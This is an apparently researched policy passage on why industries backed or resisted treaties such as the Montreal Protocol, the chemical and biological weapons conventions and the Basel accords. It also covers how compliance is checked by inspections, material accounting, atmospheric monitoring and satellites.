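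On 4 March 1988 DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, was still telling US senators that the evidence did not show a need for "dramatic CFC emission reductions", according to *Du Pont*, a case study by the campaign group Greenpeace. Later that month a scientific panel reported that ozone had declined over the northern hemisphere, by up to 6 per cent in winter. Within about a week DuPont promised to stop making CFCs.

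In January 1990 the company still testified that ending production by July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption", according to the Cry Wolf Project, a website that collects such warnings. A year later the company's executives were urging the EPA to go faster, and the US government moved its deadline to the end of 1995.

### Why DuPont changed its position

DuPont said that it had followed the science. In a position statement, it said it had opposed early rules because it expected ozone loss to be gradual, leaving time for research. A DuPont executive told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects during the week of the 1988 decision. Science explains the date of that decision, which came less than three weeks after Heckert's letter. It explains the 1986 shift less well, because scientists still disagreed then about whether CFCs had caused the ozone hole.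 Managers may also have had little need to discuss money in 1988, because they had already considered the commercial case for substitutes two years earlier.

The commercial case for substitutes was strong. DuPont expected them to sell for five to ten times as much as the main CFCs. Making them took advanced engineering and hundreds of millions of dollars, so few competitors could follow. Refrigerator makers would not object much to the price, since the chemical was a small part of a refrigerator's cost. The Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* valued the market at $2.7 billion a year and reported that DuPont was relying heavily on a chlorine-free compound called 134a.

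DuPont fought the EPA's proposal in 1980 even though CFCs had been a poor business since the 1970s. The proposal would have bound only American producers, who had just lost sales to Europe over aerosols. By 1986 governments were preparing to negotiate limits that would bind European producers too. Steed and the Alliance's director also believed that strict American rules were inevitable unless the industry acted. The threat of such rules was credible, since the EPA later found that cuts would benefit the United States even if it made them alone.

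There is less evidence that DuPont feared lawsuits. Maxwell and Briscoe do not list lawsuits among its motives, and a patient with skin cancer could hardly have traced the disease to one company's CFCs. Public blame probably mattered more. In 1988 DuPont's head of external affairs wanted to announce the phase-out before a competitor did, so that DuPont would get most of the credit.

The threat of American regulation seems the best explanation for the timing of DuPont's 1986 shift. The prospect of selling substitutes helps explain why the company backed a treaty instead of just trying to delay regulation. Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that politics, science and profit were all necessary, but a single case cannot establish that. Their account also relies partly on help from DuPont officials, who had reason to present the company's motives favourably.

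The profits were less certain than DuPont had hoped. Electronics firms began cleaning circuit boards with water, or stopped cleaning them, which took away the most profitable part of DuPont's remaining CFC business. In 1990 Congress taxed the extra profit from scarce CFCs and restricted HCFCs, which DuPont had expected to meet up to 40 per cent of future demand.

### Chemical makers and drug makers

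The Chemical Weapons Convention offered chemical companies no new product to sell, yet the main American trade group, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, supported it. *Strengthening the BWC* (Tucker 1998) reports that the US delegation invited the association to advise it in 1978. The association helped draft the rules on inspections and trade secrets and tested them at working plants.

The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997), the record of a hearing held nine days before the ratification vote, includes both sides of the argument. Frederick Webber, president of the Chemical Manufacturers Association, testified that the association had at first shared many of the critics' worries and had made protecting business information its top priority. Only about 200 American sites would face both reporting and inspection, and most belonged to the association's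 members.

The committee's chairman, Jesse Helms, opened the hearing by objecting that the association represented only 191 companies, while the treaty would affect at least 3,000. He quoted Donald Rumsfeld, a former defence secretary, who had argued that large companies could cope with the paperwork, which would keep smaller competitors out. A vice-president of Dixie Chemical, a Texas firm, feared that visitors could copy its processes by seeing how it arranged its equipment or what temperatures it used.

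Rumsfeld's argument gives large firms another motive for supporting regulation, but it doesn't explain all the support. A third of the association's members had sales below $100 million. A separate group of mostly small chemical makers also backed ratification, according to the White House's *Business backs the CWC*. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* suggested that the industry hoped to sell more dangerous chemicals to countries such as Iran. Webber called such charges shameful and pointed to the industry's support for export controls. A simpler explanation is that firms stood to lose export sales if the United States stayed out. The Senate approved the Convention by 74 votes to 26, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) Ratification* (1997).

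The White House's list of supporters included the main trade associations for drug and biotechnology companies. Both industries nevertheless opposed many of the inspections that governments were then discussing for the Biological Weapons Convention. From 1995 the treaty's members negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations and inspectors. The drug makers' association, PhRMA, would accept inspections only after a specific accusation, and only if three-quarters of a governing council voted for them. It also wanted the inspected company to decide which information was secret. It opposed the routine visits to declared sites that several European governments wanted.

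Drug companies had more valuable secrets to lose than chemical companies did. Tucker reports an estimate that the DNA sequences in the microbe that makes human insulin were worth more than $1 billion. An inspector who left with a live sample might have the most valuable part of the process, while one who saw a chemical plant's pipework would still have to build a similar plant. Drug companies also feared that even a false accusation of making biological weapons would ruin their reputation.

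PhRMA also expected visits to be expensive and to find little. A 50-litre fermenter could produce a militarily useful quantity of anthrax within weeks, and a state that wanted to cheat could use a secret site. Supporters answered that random visits would at least deter governments from misusing declared plants and help check their declarations.

The drug industry had less influence over the draft than chemical makers had over theirs. Tucker writes that the White House largely excluded the industry when preparing the American position. The industry had also had a bad experience in 1994, when the State Department mishandled a visit by Russian inspectors to a Pfizer plant in Indiana.

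The two industries differed in several ways, so comparing them cannot show how much early involvement mattered. Chemical makers may have cooperated because they had less to lose, but Webber's testimony suggests that helping to write the rules reduced their concerns. CSIS, a Washington research institute, later found more than a dozen senior drug-industry scientists and managers willing to plan trial inspections, though they were volunteers and their companies might not have agreed (CSIS 2004).

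### The rejected protocol and the talks in 2026

On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, announced that the United States would not support the draft protocol, which he said would not improve verification and would put security and business secrets at risk. According to USINFO's *Transcript* (2001), Mahley denied that lobbying by drug companies had decided the matter. The government had reasons of its own, because the Defense Department wanted to protect its research on defences against biological weapons. In the 1990s the department had joined the Energy and Commerce departments in opposing random visits.

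The industry probably also had an indirect influence. It demanded limits on access that made inspections less likely to find anything, which strengthened the case that inspections were not worth having.

The BWC's members returned to verification in a formal working group only after their 2022 review conference. By the second day of the group's August 2026 session, negotiators had provisionally agreed on 90.6 per cent of the text of its final report, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The figure overstates their progress, because the group works by consensus and no passage binds anyone until all members accept the whole. The United States questioned the term "legally-binding" in the passages on verification, and Iran and Russia had raised objections in earlier sessions. Members also disagree about how far countries may restrict exports of biological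 materials and equipment, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026).

The working group's last scheduled session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention* (2026). Even if the group succeeds, it can only make recommendations to the 2027 review conference. The group's chair has warned that some measures may have to wait until the following conference, in 2032, unless members find a way to implement them immediately.

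### Banks and the first Basel accord

A bank that has to hold more capital has no better product to sell in place of its loans. Some borrowers can turn to investment funds outside the banking rules, but that business goes to the banks' competitors, and much of the risk remains. Banks therefore tend to oppose higher capital requirements. In 2023 American regulators proposed rules that would have raised them by about 19 per cent for the largest banks. Banks ran television advertisements against the plan, and in 2024 the Federal Reserve's head of supervision suggested an increase of 9 per cent instead.

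Banks have more reason to accept a requirement if it also binds their foreign competitors. In the 1980s Japanese banks, which generally held less capital than American ones, captured more than a third of international lending. Suppose two banks each lend $100 million, shareholders expect a return of 15 per cent, and borrowed money costs 5 per cent. A bank with 6 per cent capital pays $5.6 million a year for its funds, and one with 3 per cent pays $5.3 million. The second can charge 0.3 percentage points less for the same loan, which is enough to win many large corporate customers.

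American politicians wanted safer banks after the Latin American debt crisis of 1982, but American banks complained that stricter rules would help foreign rivals. An international standard met both demands. Oatley and Nabors argue that this domestic problem explains the first Basel accord better than any failure in world financial markets does. In their view, politicians sometimes design agreements to take income from foreigners, and other countries accepted the Basel accord only under American pressure.

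Ethan Kapstein's *Resolving the Regulator's Dilemma* (1989) had given more weight to shared interests. A supervisor who raised capital requirements when other countries did not would drive business abroad, but leaving them low risked a banking crisis. Every country with large international banks faced this choice, and supervisors increasingly agreed that capital was the right thing to regulate. Kapstein also recognised the pressure from Washington and London, so the main disagreement is over whether the other countries gained from the result.

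Japan obtained a valuable concession that let its banks count 45 per cent of the unrealised gains on their shareholdings towards part of the capital requirement. While Tokyo's stock market was rising, the accord therefore cost them less than it seemed to. The market crashed after 1989, which eliminated much of that capital, and Japanese banks then cut their foreign lending. But the crash and bad property loans would have hurt them under any rules, so their decline is weak evidence that the accord transferred business to American and British banks, even if its sponsors hoped that it would.

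### Was the Montreal Protocol an easy case?

Sceptics say the Montreal Protocol offers few lessons for harder problems. Fewer than six large companies dominated CFC production, and they had identified possible substitutes by the early 1980s. The cost of switching was small and spread over many users. Maxwell and Briscoe expected climate policy to be harder, because its costs would fall heavily on particular industries.

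The small number of producers is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same few companies organised effective opposition to regulation in 1980. Their small number made it easier for them to act together, but it did not determine which side they took.

The argument about substitutes depends on what governments knew in 1987. DuPont had abandoned its research on substitutes a few years earlier, and no company was selling a safe, affordable replacement for the main refrigerants. Before the treaty, producers conceded that they could develop substitutes within about five years, so negotiators had some evidence that replacements were possible. But negotiators had no proof that the new chemicals would pass toxicity tests or that firms could make them cheaply enough.

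The restrictions gave firms much of the incentive they had lacked to develop substitutes. Heckert later wrote that substitutes could never have competed on price while CFCs remained available. Once the treaty limited CFCs, research on alternatives increased, and some of the solutions came from users of CFCs. An environmental manager at an electronics firm said that "the writing was on the wall," so the firm had not waited for DuPont's replacement.

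Some of the first substitutes also caused new problems, so governments had to negotiate further limits on HCFCs and then on HFCs. The case looks easier in hindsight than it did to the people who had to find new substitutes more than once.

Regulation could lead companies to develop substitutes for CFCs partly because chemists could remove the harmful element, chlorine, and still have a good refrigerant. A company that makes botulinum vaccine has no such option, because it has to produce the toxin before inactivating it.

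## Checking compliance inside ordinary industry

A good substitute reduces a firm's reason to cheat but rarely removes it, because the old product is usually cheaper. The firm's managers know best what the factory makes, but they also have the most to lose from reporting a violation. A regime can send inspectors into the factory to check what the managers declare, or it can measure, from outside, emissions that the factory can't avoid releasing.

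### A visit to an ink maker

Suppose a British ink maker uses 12 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year, above the 10-tonne threshold for inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. UKNA's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016), a guide from the government office that applies the Convention in Britain, explains what the company can expect.

Every year the company declares how much of the chemical it has used, and the government passes the figure to the OPCW. An algorithm selects sites for inspection, taking into account the risk each seems to pose and the date of its last inspection. Inspectors visit British sites that handle Schedule 2 chemicals, such as this one, every three to four years on average.

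The company gets at least 48 hours' notice. Two to four inspectors arrive with their equipment in sealed bags. British officials check the equipment against an approved list, then escort the inspectors to the site. Managers give a briefing of up to three hours. The inspectors then look at the production units, control rooms, laboratories, warehouses and waste treatment plant. They usually also ask to see the first-aid room, where an unusual stock of medicines could suggest that staff handle something more toxic than the company has declared.

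Next the inspectors check whether the quantities add up. If the company began the year with 3 tonnes, bought 12, used 11.5 to make ink and lost 0.3 as waste, it should have 3.2 tonnes left. If the tanks hold only 1.7 tonnes, the managers have to account for the other 1.5. For Schedule 2 chemicals, the inspectors check three years of invoices, delivery notes and production records this way.

Inspectors also occasionally take samples, mainly to test for listed chemicals that should not be there. The company's staff draw the samples while the inspectors watch, and the analysis takes place on site if there is a suitable laboratory.

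The company can protect its secrets through managed access, which means inspection under agreed limits. The company may cover equipment that has nothing to do with the inspection, log off computers, or let the inspectors choose a few files at random instead of reading them all. It still has to show that it complies, and UKNA warns that routine use of these measures will arouse suspicion. Before the inspectors leave, officials make sure the inspectors have erased their hard drives and are taking no documents without the company's consent.

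Small errors in declarations are common, and the company simply corrects them. If the inspectors cannot account for the chemical, or cannot see enough of the site to rule out forbidden production, they record an "uncertainty". This is very rare, and it signals to every member of the Convention that the country may not be complying.

### How often inspectors come

OPCW (2025) counts 200 industry inspections in 2024. The rules are stricter for more dangerous chemicals, and the visits take more work.

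| Type of site | Minimum notice | Time limit | Inspections in 2024 | Inspector-days per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 24 hours | None | 11 | 21 |
| Schedule 2 | 48 hours | 96 hours | 42 | 18 |
| Schedule 3 | 120 hours | 24 hours | 10 | 10 |
| Other chemical plants | 120 hours | 24 hours | 137 | 8 |

About 5,000 sites are liable to inspection, and the average site can expect a visit once in 25 years. More than 4,000 of them are "other chemical plants", of which inspectors visit about 3 per cent a year. If inspectors chose plants at random, a government that misused one of these plants for five years would have roughly a 15 per cent chance of a visit there. The selection algorithm improves on random choice only if the declarations contain some sign of risk.

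The Convention also limits how many visits a country must accept each year. For Schedule 3 sites and other chemical plants combined, the limit is three plus 5 per cent of the country's declared sites, with a cap of 20. A country with 100 such sites can therefore receive up to eight visits, while one with 1,000 can receive up to 20. A given site's chance of a visit falls from 8 per cent to 2 per cent, so the rule is most lenient towards the countries with the largest chemical industries. China received its 500th industry inspection in 2024, according to UNODA, 27 years after the Convention took effect.

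This coverage is thin, but it may be enough for declared factories. A government planning to make nerve agent in quantity would be foolish to use a plant that foreign inspectors can enter at five days' notice. The inspections therefore at least push a weapons programme towards secret sites, which cost more to build and are harder to explain if discovered.

### Why nobody has demanded a challenge inspection

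The Convention provides challenge inspections for secret sites. Any member can demand one anywhere on another member's territory, with 12 hours' notice, and the accused government has no right to refuse. No member has ever demanded one, although several have publicly accused others of violations.

The incentives explain much of this. A government that demands an inspection has to present its evidence, which may expose a spy or show what its satellites can see. The accused government can keep inspectors out of the site for up to 108 hours after they reach the country. Including the notice period, it has about five days to move a small stockpile, though inspectors can watch the exits for part of that time and chemical residues are harder to remove. If the inspectors find nothing, the accuser is embarrassed and the accused can claim that the OPCW has cleared it. The accused may also retaliate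 by demanding to inspect one of the accuser's defence laboratories.

Governments have less confrontational options. They can question each other privately, and in Syria they relied on special missions. One team has been trying to clear up gaps in Syria's declarations since 2014, and another investigates reports of chemical attacks. According to the OPCW, non-routine missions took 820 inspector-days in 2024, more than a third as many as all industry inspections.

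Each year without a challenge inspection probably makes the first one harder to request, because the request would look like a graver accusation. The threat of an inspection may still deter some governments, but the fact that nobody has requested one doesn't show whether it does.

### Counting nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency uses the same kind of bookkeeping as the inspectors at the ink maker, but much more precisely. A nuclear plant measures the material that enters and leaves, and inspectors check the measurements and install seals and cameras. They call any shortfall "material unaccounted for":

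opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The Agency tries to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", which is roughly what a country would need for a first bomb (8 kilograms for plutonium). If the material is ready for use in a weapon, the Agency aims to detect the loss within a month. Its inspectors make about 3,000 visits a year to some 1,300 sites.

Material accounting suits few goods other than nuclear material, which is rare and expensive and gives off radiation that identifies it. Operators would have to track nuclear material closely for safety even if no treaty existed. But thiodiglycol goes into ink that printers use up, and a few per cent of the carbon tetrachloride at a chemical works may leak away, so a missing 1 per cent could result from a leak, a faulty gauge or theft.

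Accounting becomes difficult even for plutonium when the quantities are large. If a plant separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year from spent fuel and measures it with an uncertainty of 1 per cent, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. If inspectors relied on a yearly balance and accepted a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, they would have a 95 per cent chance of detecting a loss only if it exceeded about 260 kilograms. Inspectors therefore draw up balances more often and depend heavily on cameras, seals and instruments that run continuously.

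Accounting also covers only the material that a government declares. Before 1991 Iraq carried out secret nuclear weapons work at Tuwaitha, the research centre where inspectors regularly checked its declared material. In 1997 the Agency adopted a stronger model agreement, which gives inspectors access to more places and lets them wipe surfaces for microscopic traces of uranium or plutonium. Countries may choose whether to accept it, and most now have.

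### Supervisors who grade one another

Since 2012, the Basel Committee's members have reviewed one another's rules, but the Committee does not send anyone to inspect banks' loan files. Supervisors from several countries compare a member's regulations with the Basel text, clause by clause, and estimate how much each difference changes the capital ratios of that member's main banks. They then publish a grade of "compliant", "largely compliant", "materially non-compliant" or "non-compliant".

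In December 2014 the reviewers graded the United States "largely compliant" and the European Union "materially non-compliant", the second-lowest grade. The EU met the standard fully in 8 of 14 areas. Its derivatives rules received the lowest grade because they exempted banks from holding capital against certain losses on trades with ordinary companies, pension funds and governments. The United States did badly on securitisation, the packaging of loans for sale to investors.

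Some countries changed their rules during a review to get a better grade. But the EU kept its derivatives exemption, and kept it again when it revised its banking law in 2024. The exemption made it cheaper for European companies to insure themselves against changes in interest rates and currencies, which evidently mattered more to EU governments than a poor grade.

The reviews are also limited because they mainly assess rules on paper. A country can be rated "compliant" while its supervisors approve a bank's optimistic estimates of risk. The Committee's comparison of banks' models showed how widely such estimates differ, but finding out which bank is wrong requires examining the banks' borrowers, and only the national supervisor can do that.

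### Watching the catch

Fishing boats often work far from any official. Governments track larger boats with satellite transponders, which report their position about every hour. The track can show that a boat entered a closed area, and the boat's speed and turns often show whether it was fishing, but neither shows what it caught.

Observers on board can record a vessel's catch. The commission that manages tuna fishing in the western and central Pacific requires nearly every large purse seiner to carry an observer. For longliners, which trail lines with thousands of hooks, it requires observers for only 5 per cent of the fishing, and many fleets have failed to provide even that.

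Partial coverage also gives misleading results if crews behave better when someone is watching. Suppose a fleet makes 100 trips and takes observers on five. A crew throws away 2 tonnes of undersized fish on an observed trip and 10 tonnes on any other. Scientists who scale up the observers' records will estimate that the fleet discarded 200 tonnes, when it discarded 960. Observers also live for weeks among the people whose offences they are supposed to report. Some have described threats and bribes, and several have disappeared at sea.

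In port, officials can weigh the fish and compare the result with the captain's logbook and the buyer's records. This works well when the buyer and seller have no reason to report the same false figure, as with the Japanese import records that revealed outsiders' catches of Atlantic bluefin. It works less well when boats transfer their fish at sea to a refrigerated ship that mixes catches from many boats.

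### The Soviet whaling records

Soviet whaling shows how badly self-reporting can fail when the government cheats. For decades after 1948, Soviet fleets killed protected species, undersized whales and mothers with calves, and sent false figures to the International Whaling Commission. Yulia Ivashchenko and Phillip Clapham estimated in *Too Much Is Never Enough* (2014) that Soviet ships killed about 534,000 whales in the twentieth century and left nearly 179,000 of them out of official reports. In the southern oceans, the Soviet Union reported killing 2,710 humpbacks after the Second World War but actually killed more than 48,000.

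International whaling rules required inspectors on every factory ship, but each government appointed its own citizens. Soviet inspectors worked for the state that set the fleets' production targets, and crews earned bonuses for exceeding them. Biologists on the ships knew the real catch numbers, and a few secretly kept copies. The public didn't learn that the Soviet Union had falsified its catch reports until 1993, when Alexey Yablokov, an adviser to the Russian president, revealed it.

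Whaling countries' apparently good record of keeping to their quotas was partly fabricated. Scientists had used the false catch figures to judge how many whales could be caught without depleting the population.

Most of the cheating stopped after 1972, when whaling countries began to exchange observers. That suggests foreign inspectors would have helped during the years when members discussed such a scheme without adopting it. But by 1972 the fleets had already destroyed many of the populations they might have hunted illegally, so the observers were probably not the only reason cheating declined.

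### The CFC-11 that should not have existed

The Montreal Protocol has no inspectors and relies on figures that governments submit. By the end of October 2025, 194 of the 198 parties had reported their data for 2024, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025). That is an excellent response rate, but the figures can still omit illegal production, because a government may not know about an illegal factory or may not want to report its output.

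The atmosphere provides a separate check. CFC-11 takes about half a century to break down, so its concentration should have fallen steadily after production ended in 2010, even as old insulating foam kept leaking some of the gas. Remote stations measured a steady decline from 2002 to 2012, but it then slowed by about half. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues reported in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* that somebody was most likely releasing about 13,000 tonnes a year more than before. The gap between concentrations in the northern and southern hemispheres had also widened, which pointed to a source in the north.

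To narrow the search, scientists turned to two stations near the suspected source, one at Gosan on the South Korean island of Jeju and the other on Hateruma, a small Japanese island near Taiwan. The stations measure clean background air when the wind comes from Siberia or the open ocean, but concentrations jump for hours or days when it comes from an industrial region.

*Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) used these jumps to locate the source of much of the new CFC-11. Emissions from eastern China were 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, and the increase was mostly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The rise in eastern China accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase. The rest might have come from places where no station was close enough to detect it.

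### From air samples to tonnes

*A rise in HFC-23 emissions from eastern Asia since 2015* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2023) describes how such estimates work. The Gosan station analyses an air sample every two hours. For each sample, a computer model releases 50,000 imaginary particles at the station and uses weather records to trace them backwards for 20 days. If many of them pass close to the ground over Shandong, the sample is sensitive to Shandong's emissions. Repeating this for thousands of samples shows how much a tonne emitted in each area would raise the concentration at Gosan.

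The scientists then look for the set of emissions that best explains the measurements. Many different maps could fit equally well, so they begin with a rough estimate from other sources and let the measurements correct it. With only one region, the calculation is simple. Suppose the initial estimate is 3,000 tonnes a year, give or take 3,000, while the air samples imply 6,000, give or take 1,000. If p is the region's emissions in thousands of tonnes, the best estimate is the one that makes this sum as small as possible:

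(p − 3)² ÷ 3² + (p − 6)² ÷ 1²

The answer is 5,700 tonnes, with an uncertainty of about 950 tonnes. It is close to the figure from the air samples because the initial estimate was so vague.

The instruments contribute little of the error. In the study by Park and colleagues, the instruments were accurate to within 1 per cent, while the allowance for errors in the wind model was about 6 per cent of the background concentration. That allowance was 2 parts per trillion in 2019, and the average jump at Gosan over the whole period was only about 3 parts per trillion. A single sample therefore proves very little, and the estimates depend on averaging thousands of them.

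The estimated increase in CFC-11 emissions was 7,000 tonnes with a standard deviation of 3,000, so there is about a two-in-three chance that the true figure lies between 4,000 and 10,000. This is too imprecise to calculate a fine, but it leaves little doubt that emissions rose. The method can usually identify a province but not a factory, and it can be wrong if the weather records are wrong about the wind. Scientists guard against this by running several models, and they used four for the later CFC-11 estimates.

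### What happened next

In 2018 investigators from the campaign group EIA talked to Chinese foam makers, many of whom openly said they used CFC-11 because it was cheaper, which air samples could not have shown. The Chinese authorities then inspected more than a thousand firms, closed some illegal plants and tightened their supervision of carbon tetrachloride, the raw material for CFC-11. They reported finding far smaller amounts than the atmospheric estimates implied.

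Emissions still fell quickly. Rigby's *Rapid reduction in CFC-11 emissions globally and from China* reports that the rise in both global and Chinese emissions had reversed by 2019. Emissions from eastern China were down to about 5,000 tonnes a year, some 10,000 less than in 2014–2017 and slightly below the level before the illegal production began. That production does not seem to have substantially delayed the ozone layer's recovery.

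Publication of the evidence may not explain the whole decline. Emissions of carbon tetrachloride and CFC-12, which can escape when factories make CFC-11, started to fall one to two years before CFC-11 emissions did. Illegal production was therefore probably declining in 2017 and 2018, and may have started to decline before the first paper appeared in May 2018. Existing foam will also continue to leak CFC-11. By 2019 eastern China may have held up to 112,000 tonnes more CFC-11 in foam and other products than before 2013.

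### The HFC-23 gap

Measurements at the same stations show a larger discrepancy in HFC-23, the by-product for which factories once earned carbon credits. Global emissions are easier to estimate than regional ones because the calculation does not depend on the wind. One part per trillion of HFC-23 across the whole atmosphere weighs about 12,400 tonnes. In 2023 the concentration rose by 0.97 parts per trillion, or about 12,000 tonnes. The gas lasts 228 years on average, so about 2,000 of the 456,000 tonnes already in the air broke down that year. Emissions must also have replaced this loss, so they totalled about 14,000 tonnes.

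A fuller calculation in *Report of the Scientific Assessment Panel in response to Decision XXXVI/3* (Montzka, Burkholder and colleagues, 2025) gives 14,200 tonnes, with an uncertainty of 700 tonnes. This is 11,400 to 12,800 tonnes more than governments' reports imply. Measured by its effect on the climate over a century, the difference is equivalent to about 170 million to 190 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year.

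The two sets of figures agreed well for 20 years until the gap opened in 2015, when factories in China and India were supposed to be destroying much more HFC-23. In *Increase in global emissions of HFC-23 despite near-total expected reductions*, Stanley, Say and colleagues (2020) calculated that global emissions should have fallen by 87 per cent between 2014 and 2017, but they rose.

The market for HFC-23 credits had collapsed shortly before, so factories had to burn the gas at their own expense, which could explain the gap. In 2025, the Protocol's technical advisers noted the coincidence but called any link speculative.

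Eastern China emitted about 5,600 tonnes of HFC-23 in 2023, while the Chinese government reported 900 for the whole country. That difference accounts for about 40 per cent of the global gap between actual and reported emissions. Park and colleagues think the more likely cause is that known plants destroy less HFC-23 than they report. A secret factory is unlikely, because they calculated that eastern China's unexplained emissions from 2015 to 2019 would require 977,000 tonnes of unreported HCFC-22, the refrigerant whose manufacture creates HFC-23. This is well above the region's entire known output for 2018, and there is no sign of it in the amount of HCFC-22 in the air.

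Adam, Western and colleagues (2024), in *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment*, reach a similar conclusion. China reported destroying 99.8 per cent of HFC-23 from 2018 onwards, up from 45 per cent in 2015, yet emissions from its eastern provinces were about the same in 2021–2023 as in 2015. They say the gas might also have unidentified sources. But generous estimates for other known industrial processes explain no more than 1,500 tonnes of the gap, and atmospheric reactions add at most a few hundred tonnes.

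Park and colleagues estimated that eastern China emitted 9,500 tonnes of the gas in 2019, and a revised method later reduced the estimate to about 8,000. Both figures are many times what emissions would have been if China had destroyed as much of the gas as it reported.

Global emissions in 2023 were 16 per cent below their peak in 2018–2019, although plants were making more HCFC-22. The plants must be destroying a good deal of the by-product, because emissions would be about twice as high if they destroyed none. Even so, they released about 1.1 tonnes for every 100 tonnes of HCFC-22 they made, while the Multilateral Fund's projects allow only 0.1 tonnes.

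### Why one case was corrected and the other was not

Governments have discussed HFC-23 at length but agreed on little. In 2025 it took up more negotiating-group time than any other subject, according to EIA. One delegation proposed asking the scientists for more detail on the discrepancy in eastern China. Others objected to naming a region, and the negotiators removed the reference, Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported. The Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol then adopted *Decision XXXVII/2*, which asked the expert panels for another update and invited countries to provide information voluntarily.

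The November 2026 meeting in Kigali called for voluntary data-sharing and requested further scientific analysis, but did little else. The parties also discussed new monitoring stations, especially in the global South, but made no decision because they could not agree on matters such as arrangements for host countries, according to the Ozone Secretariat.

CFC-11 turned out differently from HFC-23, although the atmospheric evidence was of similar quality. In both cases, scientists used some of the same instruments to trace roughly half of the unexplained emissions, or a little less, to eastern China. But the law was clearer for CFC-11. Making it was illegal for almost any purpose, so a new source of the gas was itself evidence of a violation. HFC-23 forms in lawful factories, and the Kigali Amendment requires its members to destroy it only "to the extent practicable". A government can dispute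 what is practicable, or suggest that the gas comes from somewhere else.

The Chinese government could close the CFC-11 makers without admitting any fault of its own, because they were mostly small, illegal businesses. But the HFC-23 appears to come from large plants that the government licenses and whose results it has reported to the Multilateral Fund, so acting on the atmospheric estimates would mean conceding that those reports were wrong.

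Evidence from inside the factories may also have made a difference. Foam makers told investigators what they were using, but no outsider has published measurements from the chimneys of the HCFC-22 plants. With only two cases, it is hard to say which difference mattered most, but the legal difference could be reduced in advance. A rule that set a numerical limit for every plant and required instruments on the chimneys would have left less to dispute.

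### Boats that radar can see

Satellites offer a similar outside check on fishing. Many ships broadcast their position by radio to avoid collisions, but a captain can switch the transmitter off. Radar satellites detect metal hulls through cloud and at night, whether or not the crew cooperates.

In *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea* (2024), Fernando Paolo and colleagues compared radar images from 2017 to 2021 with the positions that ships broadcast publicly. About three-quarters of the industrial fishing vessels they detected did not appear in the public tracking data. Many of these boats were probably fishing legally, since not every country requires them to broadcast and some boats report their position privately to their own government. The images covered mainly coastal waters and missed many small boats.

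A stronger case of suspected violations comes from the waters off North Korea, where United Nations sanctions forbid foreign fishing. Jaeyoon Park and colleagues, in *Illuminating dark fishing fleets in North Korea* (2020), combined several kinds of satellite data and counted more than 900 vessels of Chinese origin there in 2017. They estimated that the fleet caught squid worth more than $440 million over two years. The study did not require either government to let anyone on board. But the satellites could only locate the boats, so the researchers had to infer the size of the catch.

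### What an outside observer needs

Outside detection works when the forbidden activity leaves a physical trace that the firm cannot hide and that others can measure without its consent. A factory could in principle avoid detection by capturing all its HFC-23, but it would then be complying. Others can still detect a fishing boat by its hull after it turns off its radio.

The trace must also have few sources other than the violation, and it must reach an instrument. Eastern China happens to lie upwind of two countries with excellent stations. According to Adam and colleagues, about 8,300 of the 14,000 tonnes of HFC-23 released in 2023 came from outside eastern Asia, and scientists could attribute only a small part of that to any particular place. India reported no emissions from its HCFC-22 plants in 2021 and 2022, but no station was positioned to check this. Stations can measure a firm's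 emissions without its consent, but some government has to agree to host them.

Many restricted activities leave no trace that can be detected from outside. A bank can underestimate its borrowers' chances of default without any visible sign, and a sealed fermenter growing anthrax may look the same as one growing vaccine. Inspectors have to enter the site or read its records, which requires permission from a government that may have something to hide.

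## Violations, weakening and withdrawal

When inspectors or air samples reveal a violation, the other members must decide how to respond. A regime can also weaken openly, when its members agree to loosen the rules or when one member leaves or delays applying rules it has accepted.

### Russia's late phase-out

In 1992 the parties to the Montreal Protocol adopted a procedure for handling violations. A government can report another government or itself, and the Ozone Secretariat can also raise a case. A committee of ten parties looks for a solution with the government concerned and sends its recommendations to the yearly meeting of all parties. The meeting can offer help, issue a caution or suspend some of the government's rights under the treaty, including those concerning trade and funding.

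The hardest case came in 1995, when Russia, Ukraine, Belarus, Bulgaria and Poland declared jointly that they might not meet their obligations. Developed countries had to give up CFCs by January 1996. The Soviet Union had joined as a developed country, so its successor states inherited the early deadline and had no claim on the Multilateral Fund, although their economies had collapsed. The parties treated the declaration as a self-report, according to UNEP's *Decision VII/18*.

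Russia wanted a grace period until 2000. The parties left its deadline unchanged but made international help depend on a phase-out plan and regular reports. They also told Russia to limit exports of the chemicals to other former Soviet states, because its factories could otherwise have supplied customers whose own suppliers had just closed. The parties adopted the decision over Russia's objection.

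The money came mainly from the Global Environment Facility, an international fund that paid only after the committee approved. According to the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), Russia was in violation in 1996, and the parties expected it to be again in 1997. But its production of ozone-depleting chemicals fell from 118,000 tonnes in 1990 to about 12,000 in 1998, and its consumption from 70,000 tonnes to under 10,000, according to the World Bank. Donor countries then paid the remaining producers to close. edie's *Donors commit funds to close Russia’s CFC factories* quoted the head of UNEP as saying that the closures would remove half of the world's capacity to make CFCs and halons. Production stopped in December 2000, almost five years late.

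The procedure accounts for only part of the decline. The Russian economy shrank by roughly 40 per cent in those years, so factories would have made fewer refrigerators and spray cans in any case. The payments probably mattered most at the end, when they led owners to scrap plants that could have restarted once the economy recovered.

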